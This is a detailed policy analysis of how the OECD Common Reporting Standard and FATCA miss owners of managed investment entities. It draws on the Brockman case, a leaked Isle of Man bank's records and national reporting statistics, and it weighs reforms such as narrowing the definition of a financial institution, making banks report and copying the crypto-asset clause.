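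The drafters may have assumed that France doesn't need a foreign report about a French company because it can demand and audit the company's accounts itself. But France would first need a reason to suspect something, and the report from Jersey would have provided one. *Tax Evasion and Incomplete Tax Transparency* observes that some tax authorities may now know more about their residents' financial assets abroad than about their assets at home. The gap in reporting is likely to matter most in those countries.

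### The Brockman case

Robert Brockman's companies used financial institution status in this way under FATCA. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged the billionaire software executive with 39 counts, including tax evasion, wire fraud and money laundering. The Senate Finance Committee investigated the case for a year and put the income he allegedly concealed at $2.7 billion, while ThinkAdvisor's *Offshore Tax Loophole Helps Americans Cheat IRS, Senate Says* (2022) puts it at $2 billion.

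According to the committee, Brockman held the money through companies he created in several countries. Point Investments, a Bermuda company, allegedly accounted for $2.3 billion of the hidden income. Three other important companies were in Nevis. Brockman's lawyer, Evatt Tamine, and other associates signed for the accounts.

When FATCA took effect, the companies registered as financial institutions with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The IRS gave each an identification number, and the companies used their status as financial institutions with the banks that held their money, including the Swiss bank Mirabaud.

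At least one very large transfer took place before FATCA. InvestmentNews' *Offshore loophole helps Americans evade taxes, Senate report says* explains that this did not excuse the bank, because the law later required banks to flag American-owned accounts regardless of when they were opened. But Mirabaud and another Swiss bank argued that "no further review, identification, or reporting" was necessary because the companies had IRS numbers.

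The companies themselves should have reported Brockman but did not. The evidence that led to the charges came from a whistleblower and from alleged co-conspirators.

The committee published its report in August 2022 and called the arrangement the "shell bank loophole". It found that the IRS almost always approved registrations without meaningful investigation. More than 84,000 entities in the Cayman Islands alone had IRS numbers. The IRS told the committee that it lacked resources and that the number of institutions made proper checks extremely difficult.

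Brockman pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers argued that he had dementia. He died in August 2022, aged 81, before the case came to trial, so no criminal court decided whether the allegations were true.

The IRS, which had assessed a tax bill of $1.4 billion by February 2022, continued its civil case against the estate. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Estate Settles Tax Fraud Case for $750 Million* (2025), the estate agreed to pay $456 million in back taxes and $294 million in penalties, and the US Tax Court approved the settlement on 23 December 2025. The total is a little over half of the IRS's assessment.

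### Whether the banks should have noticed

The committee also asked whether the size of the accounts should have made the Swiss banks suspicious. Its report states that a bank would have had to report the accounts if it had reason to know that an American owned them.

Noked and Marcone think the committee got the law wrong. Under FATCA, a bank generally doesn't have to report the American owner of another financial institution, even if it knows who the owner is. They describe two exceptions. If the bank has reason to know that the other institution is really a passive NFE, it must report the controlling persons. If the bank has reason to know that the other institution is breaking its FATCA duties, it must report that institution as non-compliant.

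Neither exception is likely to come up often. Many private companies meet the definition of a financial institution, so the bank has no reason to doubt the label. The bank also has no duty to monitor the company's reporting, so it may never learn that a report is missing. In its later investigation of Credit Suisse, the committee asked the IRS to explain when Swiss banks have "reason to know" about a problem. Clearer guidance could help a bank recognise a false label, but it would not help if the label is correct and the company fails to file.

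### Why the case matters for the CRS

Brockman's accounts would not have been reportable under the CRS, because the United States doesn't take part in it. The case is still relevant because the CRS and FATCA share most of the rules involved. The OECD says it based the CRS definition of an investment entity on the US regulations for FATCA. Both systems also let banks rely on a company's own statement of its status, within similar limits.

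If Brockman had lived in France, a Swiss bank could have applied the CRS to Point Investments in much the same way, as long as another financial institution managed some of Point's assets. The safeguard for entities in countries outside the CRS would not have applied, because Bermuda participates in the CRS.

The CRS definition requires half of a managed entity's income to come from financial assets. Most countries apply FATCA through agreements with the United States, and the definition in those agreements leaves out this condition. The CRS is therefore slightly stricter on paper, but a portfolio company will usually meet the condition.

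Other differences make the CRS weaker. FATCA has a single public register, and the United States can impose a 30% withholding tax on certain payments to institutions that do not comply. The CRS has neither. The United States also had a direct interest in finding Brockman because he owed it tax. Under the CRS, for example, Cayman Islands authorities would have to audit a local company to help France collect tax.

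Noked and Marcone's example for the CRS is a hypothetical French owner with a Cayman company and a bank account in Singapore. The argument that the same thing can happen under the CRS therefore rests on a comparison of the rules, supported by one real case under FATCA. Neither the comparison nor the case shows how much money such companies hold.

### Noked's case for making the bank report

Noked argues that the drafters gave the reporting duty to the wrong party. They could have given it to the private entity or to the institution that holds its money. Noked thinks a regulator making this kind of choice should compare how cheaply each party can report, how much the duty would distort people's behaviour, and how likely each party is to comply.

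Reporting should cost less when the bank does it. The bank already has staff and software for the CRS, and anti-money-laundering law already requires it to identify the company's owner. A family company has to learn the same rules, or pay an adviser, to report a handful of relatives. Honest families bear most of this cost because they are the ones who comply.

The current rule also gives honest owners a reason to change how they invest. A family might dismiss a good portfolio manager, move its assets to another country or restructure its companies just to avoid becoming a financial institution. It would have less reason to do this if the bank had to report in either case.

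The likelihood of compliance matters most of the three for finding hidden money. An owner who is already evading tax has much more reason to stay silent than a bank does, and can do so without anyone's help.

It isn't clear why the drafters chose differently. Noked and Marcone suggest that they may have expected more financial institutions to produce more reports, or may have been thinking mainly about banks. They also quote the introduction to the US regulations, which suggests that the broad definition was a mistake. When asked to exclude passive, non-commercial investment vehicles, the US Treasury answered that its agreements with other countries already did so, because they required an investment entity to act for customers. But the definition also covers professionally managed entities, even if they have no customers of their own.

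Noked's argument applies well to a company with one or a few owners, whom the bank has to identify anyway. It applies less well to a large investment fund, which may have thousands of investors who come and go. The fund or its administrator knows who they are, but the bank that holds the fund's cash may not, so it would make little sense to make the bank identify them.

Even for these companies, a bank can only report the owners it finds. Noked and Marcone say that the Swiss banks would have had to identify and report Brockman if his companies had been passive. In practice, the banks might have accepted the wrong name, because other people signed for the accounts and prosecutors alleged that he also used trusts. But FATCA would have required the banks to ask who controlled the companies, and someone would have had to lie to them. Under the rules that applied, the banks did not have to look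 beyond the companies' registration numbers.

### Bad design or weak enforcement

A shell bank that does not report its owner is breaking the law, so "loophole", which usually means a legal way around a rule, does not really fit. Noked and Marcone acknowledge this but use the word because the committee did. Noked preferred "noncompliance opportunity" in an earlier article.

This supports the committee's view that the main problem is enforcement. If every managed investment entity filed its reports, owners like Brockman would not be hidden. The committee blamed years of budget cuts, which left the IRS with too few people to check whether foreign institutions were reporting their American owners.

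Governments could also have tried simple checks. A company that wants a bank to accept it as a financial institution will often register with the IRS, even if it has no American owner, because the usual forms ask for an IRS number. The Cayman Islands, for example, could compare the IRS's public list with its own register and write to every company that appears only on the IRS list. Noked and Marcone knew of no tax authority that did this in 2023.

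Prosecutors can also charge the people who help. In 2017 a New York court sent the defendants in *United States v. Bandfield* to prison for helping Americans avoid FATCA with shell companies and nominees. It was the first federal prosecution for a conspiracy of this kind. Noked replies that an owner can use a private financial institution without a helper. That is true of a simple company with one bank account, but Brockman's alleged scheme involved a lawyer and several associates, and was discovered because people talked.

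Noked and Marcone mainly object that the committee never asked why there were so many financial institutions to check. By June 2023 about 440,000 had registered with the IRS. Inspectors would spend a large share of their time on private companies that are on the list only because the definition of a financial institution is so broad. Stricter screening of applications wouldn't solve this, since an owner whose company doesn't qualify as one can hire a portfolio manager so that it does.

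Missing reports are also hard to notice. Many financial institutions have no foreign owners, so they have nothing to report. From the outside, a Cayman company that hides its French shareholder looks the same as one whose shareholders all live in the Cayman Islands. To tell them apart, an inspector has to examine each company's ownership, which its bank has probably already done.

The design therefore seems to be a bigger problem than enforcement. Better enforcement could catch more owners, but governments would have to inspect hundreds of thousands of private companies to recover information that a much smaller number of banks already have. If the banks had to report instead, inspectors would still need to check that they identify the companies' owners properly, but would have fewer places to visit and a file to read at each one.

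Better enforcement would not produce a CRS report for a French company owned by a French resident, because neither the company nor the Jersey bank is required to file one.

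## Checking how many owners the reports reveal

Foreign deposits in tax havens fell by 12% to 35% after the CRS came in, according to the research that Boas and colleagues review. That fall doesn't show whether the reports name the owners of the money that stayed. To check, a researcher has to know who owns each account and whom the bank reported, and banks and tax authorities normally keep both secret.

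### The files of one Isle of Man bank

In November 2019, a group called Distributed Denial of Secrets published files a hacker had taken from the Isle of Man branch of Cayman National Bank. The files cover about 4,500 customers and 37,000 accounts from 2007 to mid-2019. Bomare and Collin used them to work out what each customer held, who owned the companies, and which accounts the CRS required the bank to report. They then compared the results with the reports the bank had prepared.

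The bank's database did not name the owners of many companies, so the researchers searched due-diligence documents and public registers by hand. They identified owners for more than 85% of the companies and could classify 62% as active, passive or investment entities. They left out trusts, which were 57% of the bank's customers, because the UK was changing its tax rules for a common type of trust in the same years.

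The data have two limits. The reports are the versions in the bank's folders, and although they have the right format and dates, nothing proves that the bank sent them. And if a customer lied to the bank about who owned a company, the researchers have the same false name. The reporting rates below therefore compare the bank's reports with the owners named in its files, who may not always be the real owners.

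### What the bank reported

In 2018, investment entities were responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held at the bank. The amounts in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

| How the owners held the money | Amount at the end of 2018 | Share that the bank reported |
|---|---|---|
| In their own names | $8 million | 98% |
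| Through active or passive companies | $26 million | 35% |
| Through investment entities | $150 million | Mostly not the bank's responsibility |

The bank reported 50% of the $34 million in the first two rows. Another 32% went unreported because of how the rules are written. The remaining 18% looked reportable to Bomare and Collin, but they found no report on it.

People who held accounts in their own names had little chance of escaping, while company owners had a good one:

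| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money held directly:** reported | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| **Money held through companies:** reported | 52% | 30% | 35% |
| Not reported because the company was active | 15% | 48% | 27% |
| Not reported because the account was below $250,000 | 17% | 6% | 10% |
| Not reported, reason unknown | 16% | 15% | 23% |

The company figures for 2018 add up to only 95%. The remaining 5% qualified for other exemptions, for example because nobody owned more than 25% of the company.

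The same bank handled both kinds of account in the same years, so weak supervision is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two reporting rates. In 2018 the rules exempted about two-thirds of the unreported company money. Most of the active companies were exempt because they were incorporated in the Isle of Man, where the bank is.

The unexplained part is harder to interpret. For example, the bank apparently filed no reports on passive companies with Indian owners, although the Isle of Man sends information to India. Bomare and Collin do not conclude that the bank broke the rules. The bank may have had information that was not in the leak, or read an ambiguous rule differently, and the researchers may have made mistakes. If their classification is right, the bank failed to report between 23% and 40% of the company money it should have.

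The company percentages also come from a small pool of money. In 2018 a single $1 million account would have made up about 4% of it, so the yearly changes may reflect only a few customers. The difference between companies and individuals is much larger than these changes and appears in all three years.

### Nominees and closed accounts

Isle of Man residents would be well placed to act as nominees for foreign owners, because the bank doesn't report people who live on the island. They made up 43% of the bank's individual customers and also appeared as the owners of many companies.

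Bomare and Collin looked for nominees indirectly. In December 2012 the Isle of Man announced that it would start reporting UK residents' accounts to the UK, under an agreement modelled on FATCA. If UK customers had responded by hiding behind islanders, islanders should have opened relatively more accounts afterwards. The researchers found no such increase between 2010 and 2017. They also note that the bank had only 191 individual customers from the island. It would have had more than 2,000 if its share of the island's personal customers had matched its 2.5% share of the island's companies.

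This is some evidence against a rush to use local nominees. But the test would miss nominees already in place before 2012 and those living in other places the bank did not have to report to, such as the United Arab Emirates.

Some customers avoided being reported by closing their accounts. The researchers compared customers whom a new agreement made reportable with customers it did not affect, over the year before and the year after. The comparison covered FATCA and the UK agreement as well as the CRS. Company owners who could be reported were about 10% more likely to close their accounts in the quarter after the announcement. Individuals reacted later, and were about 3% more likely to close their accounts three months before the date from which an open account would be reportable.

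Company owners reacted more strongly to the UK agreement than to the CRS or FATCA. The CRS had a smaller, only marginally significant effect on account closures, but it accounted for most of the fall in the money that company owners held at the bank. After FATCA, American company owners did not close more accounts than others.

People can also close a foreign account for honest reasons, such as bringing the money home and declaring it. But the number of reportable individuals at the bank fell relative to other customers for about three years after the announcements, while the number of reportable company owners did not. New company customers seem to have replaced those who left. Bomare and Collin think some of them may have used structures that the bank did not have to report, but they had not yet tested this.

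Closures also affect the 98% reporting rate for individuals, which covers only people who still had money at the bank at the end of the year. Someone who emptied an account in November does not count as a reporting failure, even if they did it to avoid being reported.

### How much depends on investment entities

The leak contains the bank's reports but not those of the investment entities, so nobody can tell from it how much of the $150 million ever reached a tax authority. The overall result depends mainly on this missing number. If *c* is the share of the investment entities' money that somebody reported, then

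coverage = 0.81*c* + 0.19 × 0.50

The first term is the money that investment entities were responsible for, and the second is the bank's part, half of which it reported. Bomare and Collin give the result for full compliance, about 90%. The other rows of this table follow from the formula.

| Share reported by investment entities (*c*) | Total coverage | Total coverage if the bank's part were fully reported |
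|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 30% | 39% |
| 0% | 10% | 19% |

The last column assumes that the bank makes no mistakes and that governments abolish the exemptions for active companies and small accounts. Together, these changes would add less than 10 percentage points, while raising *c* from 50% to 75% would add about 20. For a bank with customers like these, investment entities' compliance matters far more than anything the bank does with its own reports.

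There is no good estimate of *c*. Many of the firms responsible for the reports are professional investment advisers, company administrators and trust companies, which may comply about as well as banks do. Others are private companies that their owners control, as in the Brockman case. Because *c* measures money rather than the number of entities, a few large private companies could lower it a lot even if most entities complied.

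It could also be below 100% without anyone breaking the law, because nobody has to report the owner of an investment company if both are in the same country. The estimate of 90% for full compliance may therefore be slightly too high.

The 81% comes from one small bank, which managed about $400 million at its peak. Its deposits come from mostly the same places as those of other Isle of Man banks, though with a smaller share from North America, the Middle East and the Far East. Investment entities are common elsewhere. In 2021 the Isle of Man had 9,303 financial institutions that reported under the CRS, and only 11 of them were banks. Other tax havens also have more financial institutions per person than their income would predict. But the number of entities doesn't measure how much money they hold, and the share could be far below 81% at a bank that mainly serves individuals.

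### What the tax authorities received

Tax authorities can also count the owners in the reports they receive, but few publish the results. Boas and colleagues asked 34 countries for totals, and 19 either did not reply or refused because of confidentiality. Including figures that some governments had already published, they collected data from 16 countries, covering $3.55 trillion, about 30% of the amount reported worldwide for 2022.

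On average, entities hold 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the money. The 48% is a simple average for the seven countries that provided a breakdown, where the share ranges from 16% in South Africa to 82% in Denmark. Passive entities alone hold about a quarter of the money. They are more common in financial centres. In the reports that Germany receives, they hold 23% of the money in financial centres and 10% elsewhere.

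No country supplied every figure that would be useful for judging look-through. These are the ones that came closest, with a dash where a figure is missing:

| Country | Money held by entities | Reports matched to a taxpayer | Entity reports matched | Passive-entity accounts with owner information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | – | 95% | 72% | – |
| Denmark | 82% | – | – | 60% |
| Germany | 50% | 82% | 39% | – |
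| Norway | 79% | 96% | – | – |
| Spain | – | 96% | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 37% | – | – | 59% |

For the "owner information" in the last column, Boas and colleagues count only controlling persons whom the report labels as an owner or a beneficiary. For the other 40% of Danish accounts, Denmark can't tell from the report who benefits from the money. These reports may still name someone, such as a settlor or a managing director. Some may even name the owner without a label, since banks could often leave the role out, so the figure doesn't mean that 40% of owners are missing.

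The British figure is probably too high. It is the number of owners and beneficiaries divided by the number of accounts, so an account with three owners can offset two accounts with none.

Denmark's result is also much worse by value than by number. Of the 255 billion kroner in passive-entity accounts in 2022, only 76 billion, or 30%, had a labelled owner or beneficiary. The largest accounts seem to lack this information most often.

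### What matching can and cannot show

A tax authority has to match each report it receives to a person or company in its own records. Computers do most of the matching, using taxpayer numbers, names and dates of birth, and officials work through some of the remaining reports by hand.

Belgium's Court of Auditors examined the process for income from 2016 and 2017. Boas and colleagues give its results:

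| | Individual account holders | Entities | Controlling persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched automatically | 90% | 50% | – |
| Still unusable after manual checks | 4% | 28% | 24–30% |

Belgium therefore could not use about a quarter of the information on controlling persons, even when the foreign bank had looked through the company and reported someone. This is partly because companies have no international identification number, and foreign banks often don't know a company's domestic number. A passive company with several owners also requires several matches.

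Matching has improved since then. Among reports from outside the financial centres, Germany matched 65% of those on individuals for 2017 and 78% for 2022. The rate for entities rose only from 23% to 28%. Among reports from the financial centres, Germany matched 95% of those on individuals and 45% of those on entities for 2022.

A high matching rate is weak evidence that look-through works. If a bank reports a nominee who has a genuine taxpayer number, the report matches even though it doesn't name the real owner. If a bank wrongly classifies a company as active and files no report, the missing owner doesn't affect the rate. Matching tests whether a tax authority can use the names it receives, but someone else has to check whether they are the right names.

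A Danish research project looked for owners missing from the CRS reports by comparing the reports with records of money transfers. About 30% of taxpayers who regularly moved money to or from offshore accounts did not appear in any report. Bomare and Collin regard this as a minimum, because it covers only accounts that people held in their own names. This is much worse than the 98% at the Isle of Man bank, which suggests that the bank's record with individuals may not be typical.

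### Why double counting hides the gap

Double counting shared accounts inflates the national totals, especially for entities. For Denmark, correcting it reduces the money held directly by individuals by 13%, from 94 billion to 82 billion kroner, and the money held by entities by 47%, from 677 billion to 359 billion. Uncorrected statistics therefore exaggerate how much money look-through has uncovered.

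Of the 16 countries, only Denmark, Norway and Slovenia corrected their figures. The lack of corrections elsewhere matters when researchers compare the reports with independent estimates of the wealth households hold in financial centres. Boas and colleagues made this comparison for five countries, using estimates by the EU Tax Observatory, the research institute that published their study. They counted money that individuals held directly or through passive entities.

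| Country | Reported wealth as a share of estimated offshore wealth | After applying Denmark's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 63% | Already corrected |
| Germany | Above 100% | 72% |
| Slovenia | 44% | Already corrected |
| Spain | 63% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 52% |

The average is about 70% before the correction and 54% after it. Both figures are rough. Germany, Spain and the UK may have fewer accounts with several owners than Denmark, so the Danish correction may be too large for them. The estimates of offshore wealth are preliminary and include money in the United States, which does not send CRS reports. But even at the higher average, about 30% of the estimated wealth is missing from the reports.

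The reports reveal a lot that tax authorities did not know. In Slovenia, taxpayers had already declared only 19.7% of the accounts in the reports for 2023. Some of the others may be of a type that they did not have to declare, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the owners were hiding something.

### Peer reviews and national audits

Governments also check each other. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, an international body linked to the OECD, sends officials from some countries to assess how others apply the CRS. Its first reviews of how well the rules work in practice cover 108 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025). Most of the ratings date from 2022:

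| Rating | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| On Track | 68 (63%) | Isle of Man, Jersey, Cayman Islands, Bermuda |
| Partially Compliant | 19 (18%) | British Virgin Islands, Malta |
| Non-Compliant | 21 (19%) | Bahamas, Panama, Seychelles |

The ratings assess whether a government has and uses a proper system for checking its financial institutions, not how many owners the reports miss. The Isle of Man could be rated "On Track" while one of its banks reported only a third of the relevant company money, since most of the rest was exempt under the rules.

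A second, more thorough round began in 2023 and covers the 99 jurisdictions that committed to start exchanging in 2017 or 2018. Pairs of assessors visit each jurisdiction for several days and meet tax officials, financial supervisors and firms. They had completed 91 visits by the OECD's December 2025 update, and the final results were due in 2026.

The assessors mostly examine the government's own audits, and these are where somebody actually opens the customer files. One unnamed jurisdiction does it in three phases:

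1. Auditors interview the institution's compliance staff and read its procedures. They also obtain a list of all its accounts and choose a representative sample.
2. They examine the documents for each account in the sample to see whether staff followed the procedures.
3. They write a report with the corrections that the institution must make.

These audits found accounts that the institutions should have reported but had not, and others with no self-certification. In many more cases, the institution had a self-certification but had not properly checked that it was reasonable. For a passive company, this can be the most serious of the three failures, because the self-certification may be the institution's only evidence of where an owner is tax resident.

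Choosing the sample from the full list of accounts matters because auditors who looked only at reported accounts would never see a company that the bank had wrongly classified as active.

Since 2022 governments have carried out more than 2,400 of these in-depth reviews, covering over 20,000 financial institutions. There are many more institutions than reviews because a review of one trustee can cover many trusts. Even so, the number of institutions covered is only about twice the number of reporting institutions in the Isle of Man. Governments also examined the written procedures of 35,000 institutions and sent more than 100,000 questionnaires.

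This work uncovered about 700 institutions substantially failing to comply. It also uncovered 1.9 million accounts that institutions had reported wrongly or not at all in 2022, and 1.8 million in 2023. That is a little over 1% of the accounts reported each year, but it isn't an error rate, because auditors find errors only in the accounts they check. The OECD does not separate mistakes about controlling persons from other mistakes, such as a missing taxpayer number on an individual's account. So the largest body of audit evidence cannot show how often banks name the wrong owner, or none.

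The number of undocumented accounts, for which the institution has no information at all about where the holder lives, fell from about 1,034,000 in 2020 to 311,000. Much of the fall reflects better labelling, because the OECD attributes the high early figure mainly to institutions using the label whenever a form was missing, the mistake that Mauritius warned its institutions about.

Enforcement has become stricter. For several years, many governments preferred to correct mistakes without punishing anyone, but governments have since told the assessors of more than 4,400 penalties. Some governments still have no power to punish a controlling person who signs a false self-certification.

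National auditors have also found problems on the receiving side. Boas and colleagues, citing official sources, note that Norway made little use of CRS data before 2022, partly because the reports arrived late and did not clearly identify the account owner. Norway has since used the data more, focusing on very wealthy people.

### Signs that look-through is failing

The findings in these sources suggest several warning signs for auditors, though none of the sources lists them. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so each needs a follow-up check.

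| Sign | What may be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's anti-money-laundering files name company owners in a country, but it sends no company reports there | The bank is not using the names it already has | Compare the owners in the files with the reports, country by country |
| Reports on passive companies often name a managing director instead of an owner | The bank stops looking too early, or families have split their shares to stay below 25% | Read the ownership charts and look for shareholders who are related or act together |
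| One local resident appears as the owner of many unrelated companies | The person is a nominee | Find out who gives the payment instructions and who receives the money |
| Many older company accounts are just below $250,000 on 31 December | Owners are moving money to keep the exemption | Look for transfers out in December and back in January |
| Passive companies become active or turn into investment entities soon after a rule changes | The owners are choosing a convenient label | Ask for accounts that support the active status, or for the contract with the investment manager |
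| Company accounts close shortly before reporting starts | The money is moving to a structure that the bank does not report | Trace the last transfer, especially if it went to another company with the same owner |
| Customers certified as investment entities have filed nothing in their home country | Nobody is reporting the owners | Ask that country's tax authority whether the entity is registered and has foreign owners |

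Comparing ownership files with reports is probably the best place for an auditor to start, because the bank already has both sets of records and a mismatch identifies particular accounts. Bomare and Collin found the missing Indian owners in much the same way. The comparison cannot expose a nominee named in both sets, so the auditor also has to look at how the money moves.

A tax authority that receives reports can look for other signs that owners are missing. It may get a report on a passive company in its own country with no controlling person attached. This is correct if the owners live abroad, but worth checking if the company's tax return shows that they live in the country. The number of company reports from one financial centre may also fall sharply while the number of reports on individuals stays the same. The authority can also repeat the Danish comparison with bank transfers. If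 a French resident regularly receives money from a company's account in Jersey and no report names her, France has a reason to ask who owns the company.

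## Closing the investment-entity gap

Suppose again that a French resident owns a British Virgin Islands company with an account at a Jersey bank, which manages the company's $5 million portfolio at its own discretion. The bank knows who she is but does not report her, because her company is a financial institution and is supposed to report her itself. The four main proposals for getting her name to France differ in who does the work and in which owners they miss.

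### Narrowing the definition of a financial institution

If the woman's company were not a financial institution, it would be a passive NFE and the bank would have to report her. Noked and Marcone describe three countries whose reading of the definition produces this result.

Canada limits the term "financial institution" to 13 types of "listed financial institutions", mostly regulated firms. The list does not include a private investment company that nobody promotes to the public. In one example from the Canadian guidance, a man sets up a trust to hold his family's investments. The trust cannot tell a bank that it is a financial institution, so it has to certify whether it is active or passive. Canada adopted this rule for its FATCA agreement with the United States, so it is only an indirect precedent for the CRS.

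The Netherlands looked at who owned the entity and where its money came from. Until 2020, a private investment entity was passive if it met three conditions:

- A small group of shareholders, or members of one family, owned it.
- It did not present itself on the market as an investment fund.
- It had not raised capital from the market and was not going to.

Luxembourg applies the FATF's definition of a financial institution to managed entities under the CRS. That definition covers businesses that lend, trade securities, manage portfolios or do similar work for customers. An entity does not qualify just because somebody else manages it. A company that only invests its owner's money has no customers, so it is not a financial institution.

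The woman's company would be passive under all three readings, but they would give different results for other arrangements. Suppose she sets up a fund with herself as the only investor and gets a licence in a country with weak supervision. The fund might count as a financial institution under a test based on regulation, but it would not under the Dutch test, because she owns all of it and it raises no money from anyone else.

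Noked and Marcone therefore suggest combining the tests, so that an investment entity would count as a financial institution only if it is regulated, commercial and not closely held. "Closely held" could mean that five or fewer individuals own more than half of the company, as in a US tax rule. Noked and Marcone would probably make an exception for an unregulated fund that raises money from the market, which should generally remain a financial institution.

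The Luxembourg reading has some support in the CRS, which requires governments to interpret "investment entity" consistently with the FATF's definition. But the CRS has a separate category for managed entities. If those entities needed customers too, the category would add little to the one for firms that invest for customers. An amendment would settle the question, but the OECD would need a consensus and each government would have to change its law. New guidance would be quicker to issue but easier to challenge.

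The bank would have more accounts to review, but honest owners would no longer have to pay for their companies' own CRS checks. The bank could also spot a false claim more easily, because it knows the woman is the only owner and could ask to see the company's licence.

The change would lose some information about small shareholders, because the 25% threshold would apply to them again. Governments could prevent this by setting a lower threshold for companies that lose their status as financial institutions.

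### Why one country cannot do much alone

A company's status as a financial institution depends on the law of the jurisdiction where it is resident, so Luxembourg's reading covers only companies resident in Luxembourg. A company resident in the British Virgin Islands keeps its status when it opens an account at a Luxembourg bank, unless the British Virgin Islands changes its own rules.

The Dutch government gave up its own definition of a passive entity in 2020, after OECD guidance that the definition should match the CRS. This reopened a gap that the Netherlands had closed, although uniform definitions do make the system cheaper to run.

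Noked and Marcone propose that governments could start with the tax havens where owners are most likely to set up such companies, including the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Bermuda. For FATCA, the United States could record the new interpretation in a short memorandum with each government, as it has done about 40 times on other points. If a government refused, the United States could end its FATCA agreement, and local institutions would then face stricter rules or the withholding tax. The CRS has no withholding tax, but the European Union could threaten to blacklist governments that do not adopt an amendment.

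A change limited to tax havens would miss the French company with a French owner, which nobody has to report under the current rules. Noked and Marcone think it would make little sense to put a shell bank in a country that taxes its investment income heavily. That is true if the company declares the income, but an owner who hides the Jersey account from France would probably hide the income too.

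### Making banks report every account

Parrinello, writing for the EU Tax Observatory, proposes that banks report all the accounts they maintain. This would cover the accounts of hedge funds, private equity funds, wealth managers and trust companies as well as private investment companies.

The arguments for this are much like Noked's. Parrinello adds that a bank has more to lose from a scandal than a small investment entity does, and expects costs to fall for institutions and governments because far fewer institutions would have to report.

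The proposal works well for the woman's company but could make the information about large funds worse. Suppose a fund has 1,000 investors who each hold 0.1%. Under the current rules, the fund has to report each investor who lives in a reportable country. If the fund's bank took over the reporting and applied the test for controlling persons, the bank would find nobody with a stake above 25% and might name only the managing director. To name the investors, the bank would need an up-to-date list from the fund, so it would still depend on the fund's honesty.

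The CRS already has a better rule for some of these investors. If an investor holds her fund shares through a custodian, the custodian, rather than the fund, reports her, because the custodian knows who owns the shares and the fund knows only the custodian. The same reasoning supports making the bank report the woman's company, since the bank is independent of her and knows who she is. It does not support moving the reporting duty away from the fund when investors buy shares directly from it.

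Governments could also require both the bank and the investment entity to report. Noked and Marcone point out that tax authorities could then compare the two reports. If the Jersey bank named the woman and her company had filed nothing, the British Virgin Islands would know which company to investigate. But the bank and the company would both have to pay for reporting, and France would have to recognise that the two reports covered the same money.

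Noked and Marcone recommend this double reporting for trusts that are financial institutions, because the trustee knows who received money but may not report honestly. In the earlier example of a trust with a beneficiary in Spain, Spain would learn about both the $4 million account and the $50,000 payment, instead of only one of them.

Duplicate reports would also increase the amount of personal data that a hacker could steal. Mishcon de Reya's *Letter to the OECD Secretary General following French tax hack* (2026) recalls the law firm's earlier warnings about the security of the system governments use to exchange reports, and about the hacking of CRS data held by Bulgaria. This is mainly an objection to collecting such data in bulk at all, but it is also a reason to require double reporting only where the second report adds something.

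### Enforcing the present rules

The US Senate Finance Committee, which investigated the Brockman case, wanted to keep the definition and check more carefully that companies comply. According to Noked and Marcone, it recommended that the United States

- screen companies more rigorously before giving them an IRS number as financial institutions
- consider requiring extra checks on large transfers to small, closely held financial institutions
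- expand the IRS whistleblower programme
- give the IRS more staff, since it had 40% fewer revenue agents than in 2011
- audit more foreign partnerships
- increase disclosure of large domestic accounts and align its reporting more closely with the CRS

Noked and Marcone object that none of these measures addresses the cause. Screening happens too early, because a company can meet the definition when it registers and break the law later by not reporting its owner. An American could also buy a company after it registers. If the IRS tried to identify the owners of every applicant, it would be doing the work that FATCA was meant to give to financial institutions.

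They find similar problems with the other recommendations. The recommendation on transfers does not cover assets already in an account or specify what banks should check. Whistleblowers can help only if somebody besides the owner knows about the evasion, and the firm that sets up the company may not. Joining the CRS would not close the gap, because the CRS uses a similar definition. The committee also addressed much of its advice to Congress, but the US Treasury could narrow the definition without new legislation.

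These are good reasons not to rely on enforcement alone to catch a company with one owner. But many of the investment entities behind the 81% figure at the Isle of Man bank were professional firms, which have more reason to take an inspection seriously.

Enforcement appears to change what owners do. Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage, whose research Parrinello summarises, found that strong enforcement of the CRS by tax havens increased the money people brought home by up to 73%. They found no response to the CRS where enforcement was weak.

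The other repairs depend on enforcement too. If the Jersey bank had to report the woman, someone would still have to check that it did so and that she had not put the company in a friend's name. Whistleblowers would still help find such nominees. Noked and Marcone accept that governments would need more enforcement even after closing the gap.

Under the CRS, governments such as that of the British Virgin Islands would pay most of the cost of inspecting these companies, while France would collect the tax. Governments could shift the cost by making every financial institution pay an accounting firm to audit its compliance, though honest families with small investment companies would then pay for audits too. Governments could also require advisers and banks to report arrangements that seem designed to avoid the CRS, but an adviser may have no reason to suspect an ordinary-looking investment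 company.

### Copying the crypto-asset clause

The OECD has already closed this gap for crypto-assets through its Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, which applies to exchanges and other firms that provide crypto services to customers. According to Parrinello, 76 countries had committed to it by January 2026.

A crypto firm does not have to report an entity, or look for the people behind it, if the entity is an "Excluded Person". The OECD rules list six kinds:

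- companies whose shares trade regularly on a stock exchange
- companies related to them
- government bodies
- international organisations
- central banks
- financial institutions, apart from managed investment entities

The exception in the last item refers to Section IV E(5)(b) of the rules, which defines a managed investment entity the same way the amended CRS does. The exemption therefore covers banks, insurers and firms that invest for customers, but not the woman's company. If the company had an account at a crypto exchange, the exchange would have to treat it like a passive NFE and report her.

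The clause removes the exemption that would have allowed the exchange to ignore the owner, but the company remains a financial institution. If the OECD copied the clause into the CRS and changed nothing else, the Jersey bank would report the woman, and her company would still have to report her too. This double reporting would occur only for managed investment entities.

Large funds could mostly stay outside the new rule. The OECD's commentary on the CRS treats investors in a collective fund as the fund's customers, so the fund can count as a firm that invests for customers rather than as a managed entity. On that reading, the bank in the earlier example would not have to trace the 1,000 investors. This makes the clause more practical than requiring banks to report every account.

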